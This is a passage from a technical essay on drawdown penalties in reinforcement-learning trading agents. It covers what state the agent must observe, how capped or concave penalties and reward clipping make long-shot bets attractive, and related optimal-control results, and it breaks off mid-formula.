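Applying the maximum-drawdown penalty only at the end of the episode doesn't reduce what the agent must remember, because at each step it still has to judge whether a possible loss would set a new maximum drawdown. Starting wealth can be left out of the observation if it is the same in every episode. In fixed-length episodes, the agent will usually also need to know how many steps remain.

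Observing the running peak and maximum drawdown makes training harder in one respect, because the agent has to encounter enough combinations of their values. If every training episode starts with a fresh account and lasts a year, the agent rarely practises with a large earlier drawdown on record, though an agent managing a real account for five years will often have one. A designer could cover such cases by starting some training episodes with an existing peak and maximum drawdown.

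### When the ratio of wealth to peak is enough

Some agents can replace wealth and peak with the ratio between them. *On Control of Drawdown* (Hsieh, 2026) shows when this works for an investor who wants the highest expected final wealth under a limit on percentage drawdown. The investor's full state is the pair of wealth and peak. Scaling wealth, peak and every position by the same factor also scales the next wealth and peak by that factor under the same market returns, so the percentage drawdown doesn't change.

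The best expected final wealth equals the running peak multiplied by a function of the time left and the ratio of current wealth to that peak. The best position, as a share of wealth, depends only on this ratio and the time left. Hsieh's proof assumes that returns are independent from one period to the next and that trading costs are proportional to the amount traded. If past prices help to predict returns, the agent also needs market data, but the ratio is still the only account information it needs.

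The new ratio is the old ratio times (1 + return), capped at 1, where the return is the account's own after costs. For example, a 20% return raises a ratio of 0.75 to 0.90.

The same argument applies to an agent whose reward is the change in log wealth minus a level penalty on percentage drawdown. Suppose one account has a wealth of 100 and a peak of 120, and another has 1,000 and 1,200. A 10% loss lowers the ratio of wealth to peak from 0.83 to 0.75 in both accounts. The change in log wealth and the percentage drawdown are also the same, so both accounts produce the same reward.

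A fixed fee of 5 points per trade breaks the equivalence between the small and large accounts, because it costs the small one 5% and the large one 0.5%. Minimum trade sizes, penalties measured in points, and trades large enough to move the price also break it. A penalty on maximum drawdown in per cent preserves it, but the agent then needs to observe the largest drawdown recorded so far as well as the ratio.

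### A rolling peak needs more than one number

Terry Young's original Calmar ratio used only the last 36 months. A peak over a rolling window can't be updated from just its old value and the new wealth, because an old high eventually drops out of the window and the program then needs the remaining wealth values to find the new peak.

An agent that knows only its wealth and rolling peak may be unable to distinguish two accounts that will have different drawdowns after the same loss. Suppose the rolling peak is the highest of the last three wealth readings. One account reads 120, 110 and 100, and another reads 120, 90 and 100, so both have a wealth of 100 and a rolling peak of 120. Both then fall to 95, and the reading of 120 leaves the window. The first account's peak becomes 110, for a drawdown of 13.6%, and the second's becomes 100, for a drawdown of 5%.

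The program can drop any reading that is followed by a higher one, because the earlier reading can never become the peak. It therefore keeps only one number for a steadily rising account, but if the account falls at every reading for three years, the program must keep all 36 monthly readings, or about 750 daily ones.

Computer scientists have studied the same problem in network monitoring. Ben Basat, Einziger and Friedman (2017), in *Give Me Some Slack*, note that tracking the maximum over an exact window of W items takes memory proportional to W, even for an approximate answer. If the window's length may vary a little, much less memory is enough. Their method for sums divides the data into blocks and keeps one total per block, and they extend the approach to maximums.

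A designer could track a 36-month peak by storing the highest value in each six-month block. Keeping six complete blocks and the current one takes seven numbers and covers between 36 and 42 months. A rolling maximum drawdown needs three numbers per block: the high, the low and the largest drawdown inside the block. The highs and lows are enough to calculate the largest fall between two blocks, which runs from the high of the earlier one to the low of the later one.

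A simpler option is to store only one number, the peak, and let it shrink. Each month, the program multiplies the stored peak by a factor slightly below 1 before comparing it with current wealth. The result is no longer a true 36-month peak.

### Tests of the construction

Nägele and colleagues first test their method on a two-step problem in which the score is the smaller of two rewards. The first reward is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the agent cannot influence it. The agent then chooses between a guaranteed 0 and a gamble that gives +1 with 90% probability and −2 otherwise.

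After a first reward of +1, the certain 0 lowers the score from 1 to 0. The gamble lowers it by only 0.3 on average, so the agent should take the gamble. After a first reward of −1, the certain 0 leaves the score unchanged, while the gamble lowers it by 0.1 on average. An agent that remembers the first reward can choose correctly each time and averages a score of −0.15. A method published by Cui and Yu in 2023, which adds no memory to the state, always picks the certain 0 and averages −0.5.

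Only 0.05 of that difference is due to memory, however, because an agent that always gambled would average −0.2 without remembering anything. The other 0.3 comes from an update rule that is unreliable when outcomes are random.

Nägele and colleagues' lunar-lander experiment is closer to a drawdown problem. The agent steers a simulated spacecraft in random wind, earning rewards for a safe landing and losing a little reward for using its engines. The researchers subtracted a penalty for the highest speed reached during the flight. For comparison, they trained other agents with a penalty on squared speed at every step. The two penalties correspond roughly to a maximum-drawdown penalty and a squared level penalty, respectively.

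Across several penalty weights, with five agents trained at each, the agents with the maximum-speed penalty consistently achieved a better trade-off between landing reward and top speed. This is good evidence that the construction works with a standard algorithm (PPO), but weaker evidence about memory, because the two groups had different rewards and no group had the maximum-speed penalty without the extra state. The comparison also favours the agents with the maximum-speed penalty because they were trained on the quantity used to judge them.

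The trading experiment used the Sharpe ratio, for which h contains the average return, the average squared return and the number of returns. Agents allocated money among 11 sector indices of the S&P 500 between 2006 and 2021. In each of ten periods, Nägele and colleagues trained five agents on five years of data, compared them on the following year, and tested the best one on the year after that. Some agents optimized the exact Sharpe ratio, and others optimized the differential Sharpe ratio.

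| Average Sharpe ratio | Differential version | Exact version |
|---|---|---|
| Training years | 10.51 ± 1.65 | 13.33 ± 1.14 |
| Comparison year | 1.43 ± 0.18 | 1.35 ± 0.15 |
| Test year | 0.53 ± 0.26 | 0.51 ± 0.09 |

The exact version was 27% better on the training years but no better afterwards. Nägele and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, meaning the agents learned the history they trained on instead of patterns that continued. The size of the fall supports this explanation. The training Sharpe ratios were about 20 and 26 times the test ratios, and no real skill at choosing among sector indices would produce a ratio above 10. Earlier researchers had tuned the settings for the differential version, which put the exact version at a slight disadvantage, but that can't explain why it did better in training.

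The experiment suggests that a more faithful reward and the right memory solve an optimisation problem, and that the shortage of market data is a separate problem. Overfitting may well be worse with maximum drawdown than with the Sharpe ratio, because the maximum drawdown over five years of prices can depend on a single crash, and an agent can do very well by learning to leave the market on the dates of that crash. Nägele and colleagues suggest training on realistic simulated markets.

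*Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) later repeated the comparison in the same trading environment. The differential version had a test ratio of 0.29 ± 1.22, and the method of Nägele and colleagues had 0.48 ± 0.79. The paper's own method scored 1.12 ± 0.92. It leaves the state and the rewards unchanged but changes the formula that combines future rewards into a value. With five runs per method and spreads that wide, the differences could easily be due to chance.

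Tang and colleagues also leave a full treatment of random environments to future work. Their formula summarises the rewards still to come, but the agent in the opening example has to know what has already happened to account for drawdown.

### Objectives that keep the best reward so far

The same problem and solution appear in research on maximum-reward objectives, where the agent's score is the largest single reward in an episode. These objectives suit tasks such as drug discovery, where a chemist wants one excellent molecule and doesn't care about the average quality of the candidates.

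*Maximum Reward Formulation in Reinforcement Learning* (Gottipati, Pathak et al., 2020) replaces the sum in the usual learning rule with a maximum, so the value of an action is the larger of the immediate reward and the discounted value of what follows. The rule uses no memory, and later work showed that it is reliable only if the environment and the policy are both deterministic.

*To the Max* (Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt, 2024) gives a counterexample. An agent receives 6, then chooses between a gamble on 12 or 0 and a gamble on 9 or 7, each with equal chances. Because it already has 6, the riskier gamble gives a maximum of 12 or 6, which averages 9, while the safer one gives 9 or 7, which averages 8. The agent should choose the riskier gamble. An agent that started at the second step with nothing should choose the safer one, because the riskier gamble would then average only 6. The memoryless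 rule compares 6 with 8 in both cases, so it wrongly picks the safer gamble for the agent that already has 6.

The 6 in hand works like the recorded maximum drawdown. Both limit how much a bad outcome can lower the score, so the agent can take risks up to that limit without an added penalty.

Veviurko and colleagues add the best reward so far to the state and prove that the corrected learning rule converges. If later rewards are discounted, the program must divide the stored reward by the discount factor at each step so that old and new rewards stay comparable. They tested this in a simulated maze where random actions sometimes replaced the agent's own. The agent with the stored reward solved the maze, while the version without it performed very inconsistently.

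For conditional value at risk, the stored quantity is a running total instead of a maximum. Bäuerle and Ott's original version gives the agent its whole reward at the end. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, spread the reward over the steps by giving the agent the change in its shortfall below a threshold. Without discounting, an agent that is 10 points short and then gains 4 and 8 receives rewards of 4 and 6, because the last 2 points are above the threshold. Like the step-by-step rewards for maximum drawdown, these give the agent earlier feedback.

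### Letting the agent work out the peak

A designer can also leave the peak out of the agent's observations and give the agent memory instead. A recurrent neural network passes internal numbers from one step to the next, and training determines what they hold. If wealth is among its inputs, the network could learn to track the running peak.

One line of code can compute the running peak exactly, whereas a network with memory has to learn to track it. The network must discover that a high matters, perhaps hundreds of steps before the penalty that depends on it, and small errors in the stored value can build up. Training on short stretches of data makes this harder because the peak may lie outside the stretch. A fixed window of past wealth has a similar weakness, since it omits any peak older than the window.

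The recurrent trading systems that followed Moody and Saffell's work don't necessarily solve the problem either. Feeding back the previous position helps them account for trading costs but doesn't give them the running peak. Recurrent memory seems more useful for information the designer can't define explicitly, such as current market sentiment. An agent can take the peak as an explicit input and use a recurrent network for the rest.

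The remaining option is to compute the reward from a peak that the policy does not observe, as Yerra and Allam do. Their penalty at each step is 0.1 times the square of the drawdown, measured as a fraction of the peak. At a wealth of 104, the penalty is zero if the peak is also 104 and 0.004 if the peak is 130. By the paper's formula, a one-day gain of 1% of starting wealth adds only 0.000001 to the reward, so most of the reward depends on a number that the agent has to estimate.

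Training still runs in such a case, and the policy may improve. The agent learns to respond to the average penalty for each visible state, as the agent in the opening example learned always to refuse. It can't adjust its caution as its drawdown deepens, unless other inputs happen to indicate the drawdown. The unexplained differences in reward also act as noise and slow learning. Some algorithms train a separate value estimate that is used only during training. Giving the peak to that estimate would reduce the noise but wouldn't help the policy tell the two accounts apart.

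Hiding reward-relevant history from the agent sometimes does little harm. Gottipati and colleagues tested agents on a grid of gold mines in which each mine paid only once and the agent observed only its position, not which mines were empty. Ordinary Q-learning still found the route with the highest total in all ten runs. The agent always started from the same square and its moves were deterministic, so its position on the route showed what it had already collected. In a trading account, many different price histories lead to the same wealth, so current wealth alone does not determine the running peak. The closest equivalent to the mine example is an account that rises steadily and is nearly always at its peak, where the drawdown penalty has little effect anyway.

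## When a drawdown penalty makes a long shot attractive

An agent that observes its running peak can tell how far it has fallen, but whether it then takes less risk depends on the shape of the penalty. Suppose an account peaked at 100 points and now holds 70, with one decision left in the episode. The agent can keep its 70 points or take a bet with a 10% chance of winning 30 points and a 90% chance of losing 5, which loses 1.5 points on average. The score is final wealth minus a penalty on the final drawdown.

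With a penalty of 2 for each point of drawdown, keeping the 70 points scores 70 − 60 = 10. Winning the bet scores 100 and losing it scores 65 − 70 = −5. The bet averages 5.5, so the agent declines it.

If the designer caps the penalty at 40, which it reaches at a drawdown of 20 points, keeping the 70 points scores 70 − 40 = 30. Winning still scores 100, but losing scores 65 − 40 = 25, so the bet averages 32.5 and the agent takes it. The cap never increases the penalty, yet it makes the agent accept a long shot that loses money on average.

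### The convexity rule

Let P(d) be the penalty for a drawdown of d points, M the peak and W the wealth. Below the peak, the penalty part of the score is −P(M − W). For a fixed peak, this is convex in wealth exactly where the penalty is concave in drawdown, because the minus sign turns the curve upside down. Plotting against wealth instead of drawdown also reverses the curve left to right, but that doesn't change the direction in which it bends. If the penalty is smooth, the second derivative with respect to wealth is −P″(M − W), which is positive where P″ is negative.

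An agent might have to choose between a certain drawdown of 20 points and a fair coin toss that gives a drawdown of 10 or 30 points, which also averages 20. For the certain drawdown, the linear and capped penalties are both 40. Under the linear penalty, the toss leads to a penalty of 20 or 60, which again averages 40. Under the capped penalty, it leads to 20 or 40, which averages 30, so gambling lowers the agent's expected penalty by 10.

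The capped penalty is concave only at the kink where it stops growing. The score has another kink at the peak, which bends the other way. Just below the peak, each point of wealth gained adds 3 to the score (1 from the money and 2 from the smaller penalty), while above the peak it adds only 1. An agent close to its peak may therefore refuse small bets that gain money on average, even if it would accept a bad bet at 70.

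### Five penalties and two bets

The table applies five penalties to the bet at 70. Winning scores 100 under all of them because it removes the whole drawdown.

| Penalty | Charge for a drawdown of d points | Score at 70 | Score after losing | Average score of the bet | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2d | 10 | −5 | 5.5 | Declines |
| Squared | d² ÷ 10 | −20 | −57.5 | −41.75 | Declines |
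| Hinge | 2 for each point beyond 20 | 50 | 35 | 41.5 | Declines |
| Capped | 2d, but at most 40 | 30 | 25 | 32.5 | Bets |
| Step | 40 if d is more than 20 | 30 | 25 | 32.5 | Bets |

The squared penalty is convex in drawdown, so each further point adds more penalty than the last and the score is concave. The hinge is also convex, because it is flat and then rises. It suits a designer who wants to tolerate small drawdowns, since it doesn't penalize the first 20 points but still makes the agent decline the long shot at 70. Penalizing the recorded maximum drawdown creates the same kind of hinge, with no penalty until the drawdown exceeds the old maximum.

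The step penalty makes the agent gamble when its drawdown is above the threshold and avoid risk when it is below. At a wealth of 81, the drawdown is 19 and there is no penalty. A bet with even odds of winning 10 points or losing 3 has an average gain of 3.5. Winning gives a score of 91, but losing takes the account to 78, where the penalty lowers the score to 38. The average score is 64.5, compared with 81 for doing nothing, so the agent refuses the bet. It accepts the same bet under each of the other four penalties.

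At 79, the same agent already incurs the charge and scores 39. A bet might offer it a 10% chance of winning 1 point and a 90% chance of losing 4, for an average loss of 3.5. Winning lifts the account to 80, where the charge no longer applies and the score is 80, while losing leaves a score of 35. The average score is 39.5, so the agent accepts this bad bet, although it turned down a good one when it had two more points of wealth. Replacing the jump with a steep, smooth curve would soften the change but keep both behaviours, because such a curve is convex below the threshold and concave above it.

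### What the return term can offset

Where the penalty has stopped growing, losing more money costs the agent only the money. It takes a losing bet if

chance of escape × penalty relieved > average money lost.

At 70, the left side is 10% × 40 = 4 and the right side is 1.5, so the score rises by 2.5, from 30 to 32.5. With the same stakes, the bet breaks even in money at a 14.3% chance of winning, but the agent accepts it at any chance above 6.7%.

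The test explains why a heavier penalty can make long shots more attractive. If the designer doubles the charge to 4 per point and still stops it at a drawdown of 20, the cap rises to 80 and an escape is worth twice as much. If the designer instead keeps the charge at 2 per point and moves the cap to a drawdown of 40, the agent at 70 declines this bet, because both outcomes lie where the penalty still grows. But the same problem reappears when wealth is below 60.

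How much of the penalty a win removes also depends on how high it brings the account. A win that only brings the account to 80 removes none of the capped penalty but all 40 of the step penalty, so the step penalty makes many more small, unfavourable bets attractive.

If a concave penalty has no cap, a further loss increases it, and the test must subtract that increase. For example, a penalty of 8.94 × √d also equals 40 at a drawdown of 20. At 70, where the drawdown is 30, the penalty is 49.0, and the bet lowers its average to 47.6. This saving of 1.4 is slightly less than the bet's expected loss of 1.5 points of money, so the return term is just enough to make the agent decline. With a weight of 10 instead of 8.94, the agent bets.

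A logarithmic return term offsets more of the incentive to gamble than a linear one because it is concave. Suppose the return term is 100 × ln(W ÷ 100), so a point of wealth near the peak still adds about 1 to the score. The bet now lowers the return term by 3.1 instead of 1.5. The agent still bets when an escape removes a penalty of 40, but it would decline if the cap were 30. With a smooth penalty, the score is convex only where −P″ exceeds 100 ÷ W². At a wealth of 70, −P″ for the square-root penalty is 0.0136, below the threshold of 0.0204, so the score is concave there. A logarithm cannot cancel a kink, although it can make the agent decline any particular bet.

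Some return terms can also make a long shot more attractive after losses. Abbade and Costa subtract their drawdown penalty from a differential Sharpe ratio. If z is the latest return minus its moving average, divided by volatility, the return part of the reward is z − ½ × S × z², where S is the running Sharpe ratio. This part is concave in the return while S is positive. After a run of losses, S turns negative, which makes the second term positive and this part of the reward convex.

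For example, if the average daily return is −0.1% and volatility is 1%, S is −0.1. A bet that returns 9% with a 10% chance and −1.2% otherwise loses 0.18% on average, yet its average reward is 0.39, compared with 0.10 for holding cash. If the average daily return were +0.1%, the bet would score −0.75 and cash −0.10. With the average at −0.1%, an agent in a 30% drawdown would reject the bet only if the weight on the squared increase in drawdown, measured as a fraction of the peak, were above roughly 4,500. A negative running Sharpe ratio and a deep drawdown tend to occur together, so the return term may encourage risk just when the penalty is supposed to discourage it.

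### Rewards that pay for a recovery

In the example at 70, the agent bets because a win removes the penalty. Only some drawdown rewards work like this.

A level penalty can make a long shot attractive because winning removes the penalty at every remaining step. Suppose ten steps remain, the capped penalty applies at each of them, and the agent will hold cash after the bet. Winning now avoids 400 points of penalty in total, while losing the bet loses the money only once. The agent accepts the bet if the chance of winning is above about 1.1%, compared with 6.7% when one step remains. A capped level penalty is therefore most dangerous early in an episode.

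Yerra and Allam use a level penalty without a cap, and they square the drawdown to encourage the agent to protect its gains instead of risking them for a little more profit. The bet at 70 supports that choice. The charge is 0.0090 at a drawdown of 30%, and taking the bet raises the average charge to 0.0110. The bet also loses money on average, so the penalty and the expected loss both count against it.

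An increase penalty never rewards the agent for escaping a drawdown, because recovering doesn't cancel earlier penalties. At 2 per point, the bet at 70 costs 1.5 points of money and adds an average of 9 points of penalty. Duong and Huynh prefer this form because it targets new deterioration instead of penalizing the same drawdown at every step. Even a capped increase penalty gives the agent no reason to take a losing bet at its last decision. However, a cap on each step's penalty makes the total penalty smaller for one large loss than for the same loss spread over several steps. If the penalty is 2 per point and at most 10 per step, losing 20 points at once adds a penalty of 10, while losing them over two equal steps adds 20.

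A win doesn't reduce the maximum-drawdown penalty either, because the recorded maximum never shrinks. An agent rewarded with final wealth minus this penalty, capped or not, declines every bet with negative expected value at its last decision. If more decisions remain, a win may still be useful because it leaves room for later falls in wealth that add no penalty.

### The floor under the Calmar ratio

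Recovering from a drawdown does not reduce the maximum drawdown, but it still improves the Calmar ratio by raising the return in the numerator. Over a one-year episode, the ratio also cannot fall below −1.

Suppose an agent is scored on the ratio of its return to its maximum drawdown, and its account has fallen straight from 100 to 80. Its return is −20% and its maximum drawdown is 20%, so its score is −1. If the account falls to 75, the score is −25% ÷ 25%, which is still −1. The agent can now take a bet that ends at 105 with a 10% chance and at 75 otherwise. The average outcome is 78, a loss of 2 points. A win gives a return of 5% and a score of 5% ÷ 20% = 0.25, so the average score is 0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.875. The agent takes the bet because this is higher than the −1 it would get by staying at 80.

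Nothing limits how bad such a bet can be. A 1% chance of ending at 81 and a 99% chance of losing everything gives an average Calmar ratio of −0.9995, which still beats the −1 for holding cash. Under the Calmar ratio, an agent on the floor ignores the money it expects to lose, whereas under the capped penalty it still takes that money into account.

If an account rose before it fell, its ratio is above the floor. With a starting wealth of 100, a peak of 120 and a current wealth of 80, the ratio is −20% ÷ 33.3% = −0.60. The same bet gives an average ratio of −0.585, which is slightly higher, so the agent still takes it.

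The length of the episode changes the result, because the ratio annualises the return but not the drawdown. Over a quarter of a year with compound growth, an account that falls straight from 100 to 80 has an annualised return of −59% and a ratio of −2.95. If it falls to 75 instead, the ratio is −2.73, so the agent improves its score by losing more. Over two years the ratios are −0.528 and −0.536, so the larger loss lowers the score slightly.

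The division causes trouble above the floor as well. For an account that returns 10%, each added percentage point of maximum drawdown costs less than the one before:

| Maximum drawdown rises from | Ratio falls from | Cost of the added point |
|---|---|---|
| 5% to 6% | 2.00 to 1.67 | 0.33 |
| 10% to 11% | 1.00 to 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 20% to 21% | 0.50 to 0.48 | 0.02 |

The ratio acts like a concave drawdown penalty. An agent that has already had a 20% drawdown has little reason to avoid a slightly larger one. When the return is negative, a deeper drawdown even raises the score. An account that falls from 100 to 90 and stays there scores −1, but one that falls from 100 to 80 and recovers to 90 scores −0.5.

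Subtracting the maximum drawdown from the return avoids these problems. With a weight of 1, the agent that has fallen straight to 80 scores −0.40 for holding cash and −0.465 for taking the bet, so it holds cash.

### Hidden caps

When a drawdown penalty is capped, the cap is usually a side effect of another part of the system and does not appear in the penalty's formula.

Drawdown penalties most often go flat because of reward clipping, which replaces any reward outside a fixed range with the nearest limit so that rare extreme values don't upset training. Once the reward hits the lower limit, a deeper drawdown adds no further penalty. *A Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning Reward for Financial Trading* (2025) presents bounded rewards as critical for numerical stability early in training and as a way to make clipping possible. A bound alone doesn't cause the problem. A linear penalty on percentage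 drawdown is bounded, because a drawdown can't exceed 100%, but it keeps growing until the drawdown reaches that point.

*Decomposable Reward Modeling and Realistic Environment Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Forex Trading* (Saidd, 2026) describes a currency-trading agent whose reward is the sum of 11 weighted components, clipped to the range from −1 to 1. The profit component has a weight of 1, and the penalty for forced liquidation, when the simulator closes all positions, has a weight of 2. If the liquidation component is −1 when it applies, a liquidation with a 20% loss in that step has a raw reward of about −2.2, and one with a total loss has about −3. The agent receives −1 for both, so clipping halves the liquidation penalty and removes the difference between the two losses.

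The drawdown component has a weight of only 0.05, so on ordinary steps clipping doesn't remove the larger penalty it applies beyond a severe drawdown. The trained agent's maximum drawdown on its training data was 2.31%, far from the liquidation threshold of 25% of initial capital, so the experiment doesn't show how the agent would behave close to that threshold. Saidd's program records the raw reward, the clipped reward and whether they differ, so a designer could check how often rewards are clipped in deep drawdowns.

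Saidd chose clipping because running normalisation, which rescales rewards by their recent size, changes the objective during training. Dividing the whole reward by a constant keeps the objective fixed and, unlike clipping, preserves the shape of the penalty. If the worst raw reward is −3, dividing by 3 fits it into the clipping range, although ordinary rewards also become smaller and may be harder to learn from.

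Saturating functions have the same effect without an explicit limit. A penalty of 40 × (1 − e^(−d/10)) grows at every drawdown d, but it is concave. At 70, where the drawdown is 30, the penalty is 38.0, and a further loss of 5 points raises it only to 38.8. The bet increases the score from 32.0 to 33.6, so the agent takes it. Passing the total reward through a function such as the hyperbolic tangent, which levels off at −1 and 1, flattens large penalties in a similar way.

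If the agent trades with borrowed money, an account that can't go below zero also caps its losses. Suppose its wealth is 5, its peak is 100, and a leveraged bet has a 20% chance of winning 30 points and otherwise loses 20. The bet loses 10 points on average. But if the account stops at zero and the broker absorbs the rest, the agent can lose only 5, so it gains 2 points on average. Taking the bet raises its expected score from −185 to −179 under the uncapped linear penalty, and from −897.5 to −877.5 under the squared penalty. Letting wealth go negative in the reward calculation can remove this incentive. Ending the episode at a loss limit can create a similar cap.

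A cap on a penalty affects the agent's behaviour only if the penalty reaches it. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026) describes an algorithm that caps its penalty for the variance of returns because the proof of convergence needs a bound. Early estimates can be very large, but once they settle, they stay well below the cap, so it has no effect on the final behaviour. A cap on a drawdown penalty is harder to justify this way, since a large drawdown is a real state of the account that can occur at any time.

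Other kinds of clipping don't cap the drawdown penalty. Duong and Huynh raise the penalty's weight when the VIX is high, and they clip the standardised VIX score to the range from −3 to 3. This limits the weight, but for any given weight the penalty still grows in proportion to the increase in drawdown. The clip ratio in PPO, which Yerra and Allam set to 0.2, limits how much one update changes the policy and doesn't alter the reward.

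### Rare disasters near the peak

A capped penalty can also make an agent gamble before it reaches the cap, if large enough bets are available. At a wealth of 90, the agent in the main example has a drawdown of 10, a penalty of 20 and a score of 70. Suppose it is offered a fair bet that has a 90% chance of raising its wealth to 100 and otherwise leaves it with zero. Winning scores 100 and ruin scores −40, so the bet's average score is 86. The agent would take the bet at any chance of winning above 79%, even though at 79% its average wealth falls from 90 to 79.

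This bet is the opposite of a long shot, with a likely small gain and an unlikely large loss. Both bets come from the same plan to end either at the peak or at zero. With fair odds and a peak of 100, an agent following this plan reaches the peak 10% of the time when it starts from 10 and 90% of the time when it starts from 90.

The plan follows from the score's concave envelope, the lowest concave curve that lies on or above the score. For the capped penalty, the envelope is a straight line from a score of −40 at zero wealth to 100 at the peak. Beyond the peak, it matches the score. Wherever the line lies above the score, an agent that can make fair bets raises its expected score by taking a bet that ends at either zero wealth or the peak.

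Davey and Zheng (2024), in *Deep learning methods for S shaped utility maximisation*, study an investor who compares final wealth with a benchmark. The investor's utility is concave above the benchmark and convex below it. If trading can produce any payoff and positions are unlimited, the best strategy leaves the investor with either zero wealth or wealth clearly above the benchmark. With square-root curves and equal weight on gains and losses, the envelope's line meets the utility curve at about 1.17 times a fixed benchmark. Position limits, or a benchmark that depends on risks the investor can't trade, may prevent this outcome, in which case the envelope no longer gives the right answer.

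A utility function with this shape is called S-shaped. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used one in 1979 to describe people who avoid risk when they are ahead and seek it when they are behind. Armstrong and Brigo (2017), in *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management*, point out that it can also describe a rational trader. A trader who can lose at most a job and a reputation has little reason to distinguish between a large loss and one that destroys the bank.

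Armstrong and Brigo ask whether limits on value at risk or expected shortfall, both common in practice, restrain such a trader. Value at risk is the loss that a portfolio exceeds with a set probability, and expected shortfall is another name for conditional value at risk. They prove that, in many standard market models, neither limit reduces the highest utility the trader can reach.

The trader can get round the limit by accepting a small chance of a huge loss. Suppose the average outcome in the worst 5% of cases must be no worse than −20. The trader chooses a payoff of +10 almost always and −14,990 with a chance of 1 in 10,000. The worst 5% of cases then average exactly −20, because most of them are still gains of 10. If the pain of a loss grows with its square root, the disaster lowers average utility by only 0.012, while the gains add 3.16. The trader is in effect selling insurance against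 the disaster, so the payoff costs nothing if the market prices the disaster as though its chance were 1 in 1,500. In the Black–Scholes model, the standard model of option prices, the ratio of the market's implied chance to the real one has no upper limit as events become more extreme, provided the asset's average return differs from the interest rate, so the trader can always find a suitable disaster.

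Limits based on a concave utility do work in this setting. Such a limit might cap the average squared loss, which is about 22,500 for the payoff above. A loss of 20 in each of the worst 5% of cases has the same expected shortfall, but its average squared loss is only 20. This is a good argument for penalties that grow faster than the drawdown itself, since they respond to the size of a rare disaster as well as its probability.

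The theorem applies only if the reduction in score from extreme losses grows more slowly than the losses themselves. Capping the drawdown penalty doesn't guarantee this. An agent rewarded with final wealth minus a capped penalty still loses one point of score for each unit of money it loses, so it fails the condition if its wealth can fall below zero without limit. The condition holds if the designer clips the whole reward, uses the one-year Calmar ratio, or lets the account stop at zero while the broker absorbs further losses.

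Real markets also don't sell every possible payoff. Armstrong and Brigo concede this, and expect real traders' choices to be very bad for the risk manager but not infinitely bad. *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures* (Armstrong and Brigo, 2019) tests the point. A limit on expected shortfall fails if the market contains a payoff with no cost, no measured risk and some chance of a gain, because the trader can buy it in any quantity. With normally distributed assets and a 1% tail, this would require a Sharpe ratio above 2.665, which is unrealistic over a year or less. With options on the S&P 500, the result depends heavily on the probability model. Under some plausible models with frequent extreme returns, such payoffs exist even when the limit covers only a very small tail. The analysis ignores the effect of large trades on prices, which would eventually stop the trader from buying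 more.

### When no long shot is on offer

An agent may be able to build a long shot out of ordinary trades, even if the market doesn't offer that kind of bad bet directly. This includes an agent that only moves money between cash and an index fund.

Suppose the agent at 70 can repeatedly stake 5 points at a time on a toss that it wins 48% of the time, and plans to stop at 65 or 100. It has an 11% chance of reaching 100 and loses about 1.1 points on average, which is close to the original bet. The plan takes fewer than six tosses on average. If the capped penalty applies only at the end, the chance of escaping it is worth 4.4 points, so the agent prefers the plan to holding cash. If it falls to 65, it has much the same reason to start again.

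A single toss from 70 does not reduce the penalty, because the account would still be beyond the cap at 75. A program that checks each trade separately would find only a small, slightly unfavourable bet. The incentive comes from the value of later states, which the agent learns in training.

Armstrong, Brigo and Tse (2020), in *The importance of dynamic risk constraints for limited liability operators*, study the same issue for a trader with S-shaped utility who can hold only cash and one risky asset. Without limits, a trader who trades often enough can reproduce any payoff, including the rare disasters above. A limit on expected shortfall that applies throughout the period, not only to the final outcome, can prevent this by restricting how much of the asset the trader holds, which rules out the very large positions that some payoffs require.

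The risk limit reduces the gambling but doesn't remove the incentive to gamble. In the numerical examples, the trader takes the largest exposure allowed when the account is in loss. If the asset earns no more than cash on average, the trader holds the maximum exposure when wealth is below a certain threshold and none when it is above. A tighter risk limit lowers both the maximum exposure and the threshold, while a shorter period lowers only the threshold.

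How tight the limit must be depends on who bears the losses. Armstrong and colleagues give an example with a risk-averse manager and an asset that returns 15% a year with 25% volatility. The limit applies to the trader's average loss in the worst 1% of cases over 30 trading days. A small limit helps the manager because the trader invests cautiously. With a limit above about 130% of starting capital, the manager would be better off if the trader held only cash. Their formula implies that a limit of that size lets the trader hold about six times the starting capital in the asset.

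Access to derivatives makes the limit ineffective again. A trader can hold an option position that meets the limit today and replace it whenever the market moves against it, so the measured risk stays within the limit while the potential loss grows.

The objection is therefore strongest for an agent with small positions, no borrowing and no options. Duong and Huynh's agent never bets more than its own wealth, so it can't fully recover from a deep drawdown within a few days. Saidd's agent can borrow up to 30 times its capital and can add to a losing position. Saidd penalises adding to a losing position more heavily than adding to a winning one. This discourages one way of taking a long shot but doesn't change the clipped reward that could make long shots attractive.

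## How optimal exposure changes past a drawdown threshold

An agent that trades continuously chooses a position at every moment instead of accepting or refusing a single bet. Mathematicians have solved several versions of this problem exactly using optimal-control theory, which derives the best action in every state from equations instead of by trial and error. In these solutions, an agent penalized for time spent beyond a drawdown threshold usually keeps its exposure low before the threshold and raises it sharply after crossing it.

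### Paying for time in drawdown

*Minimizing the Expected Lifetime Spent in Drawdown under Proportional Consumption* (Angoshtari, Bayraktar and Young, 2015) studies an investor who can hold a safe asset earning interest at rate r and a risky asset with average return μ and volatility σ. The investor can borrow and sell short (bet against the asset) without limit or trading costs. Each year the investor withdraws a proportion κ of wealth, and κ is greater than r, so an account held in cash shrinks.

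The investor minimises the expected time before death that wealth is below a fraction α of its running peak. Death occurs at random at a constant rate λ, which has the same effect as discounting the future at that rate. The objective is equivalent to a step penalty that applies whenever wealth is below the threshold, with no term for returns. A hard drawdown limit, such as the one in Grossman and Zhou's rule, is impossible here because the investor's withdrawals make some risk of drawdown unavoidable.

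The solution uses two numbers, γ₁ and γ₂, which are the positive and negative solutions of

δγ² − (r − κ − λ + δ)γ − λ = 0, where δ = ½ × ((μ − r) ÷ σ)².

With W for wealth and M for the running peak, the best amount to hold in the risky asset is

- below the threshold: (μ − r) ÷ σ² × (1 − γ₂) × W
- above the threshold: (μ − r) ÷ σ² × M × (1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂) ÷ (γ₁ − γ₂) × (v^(γ₁ − 1) − v^(γ₂ − 1))

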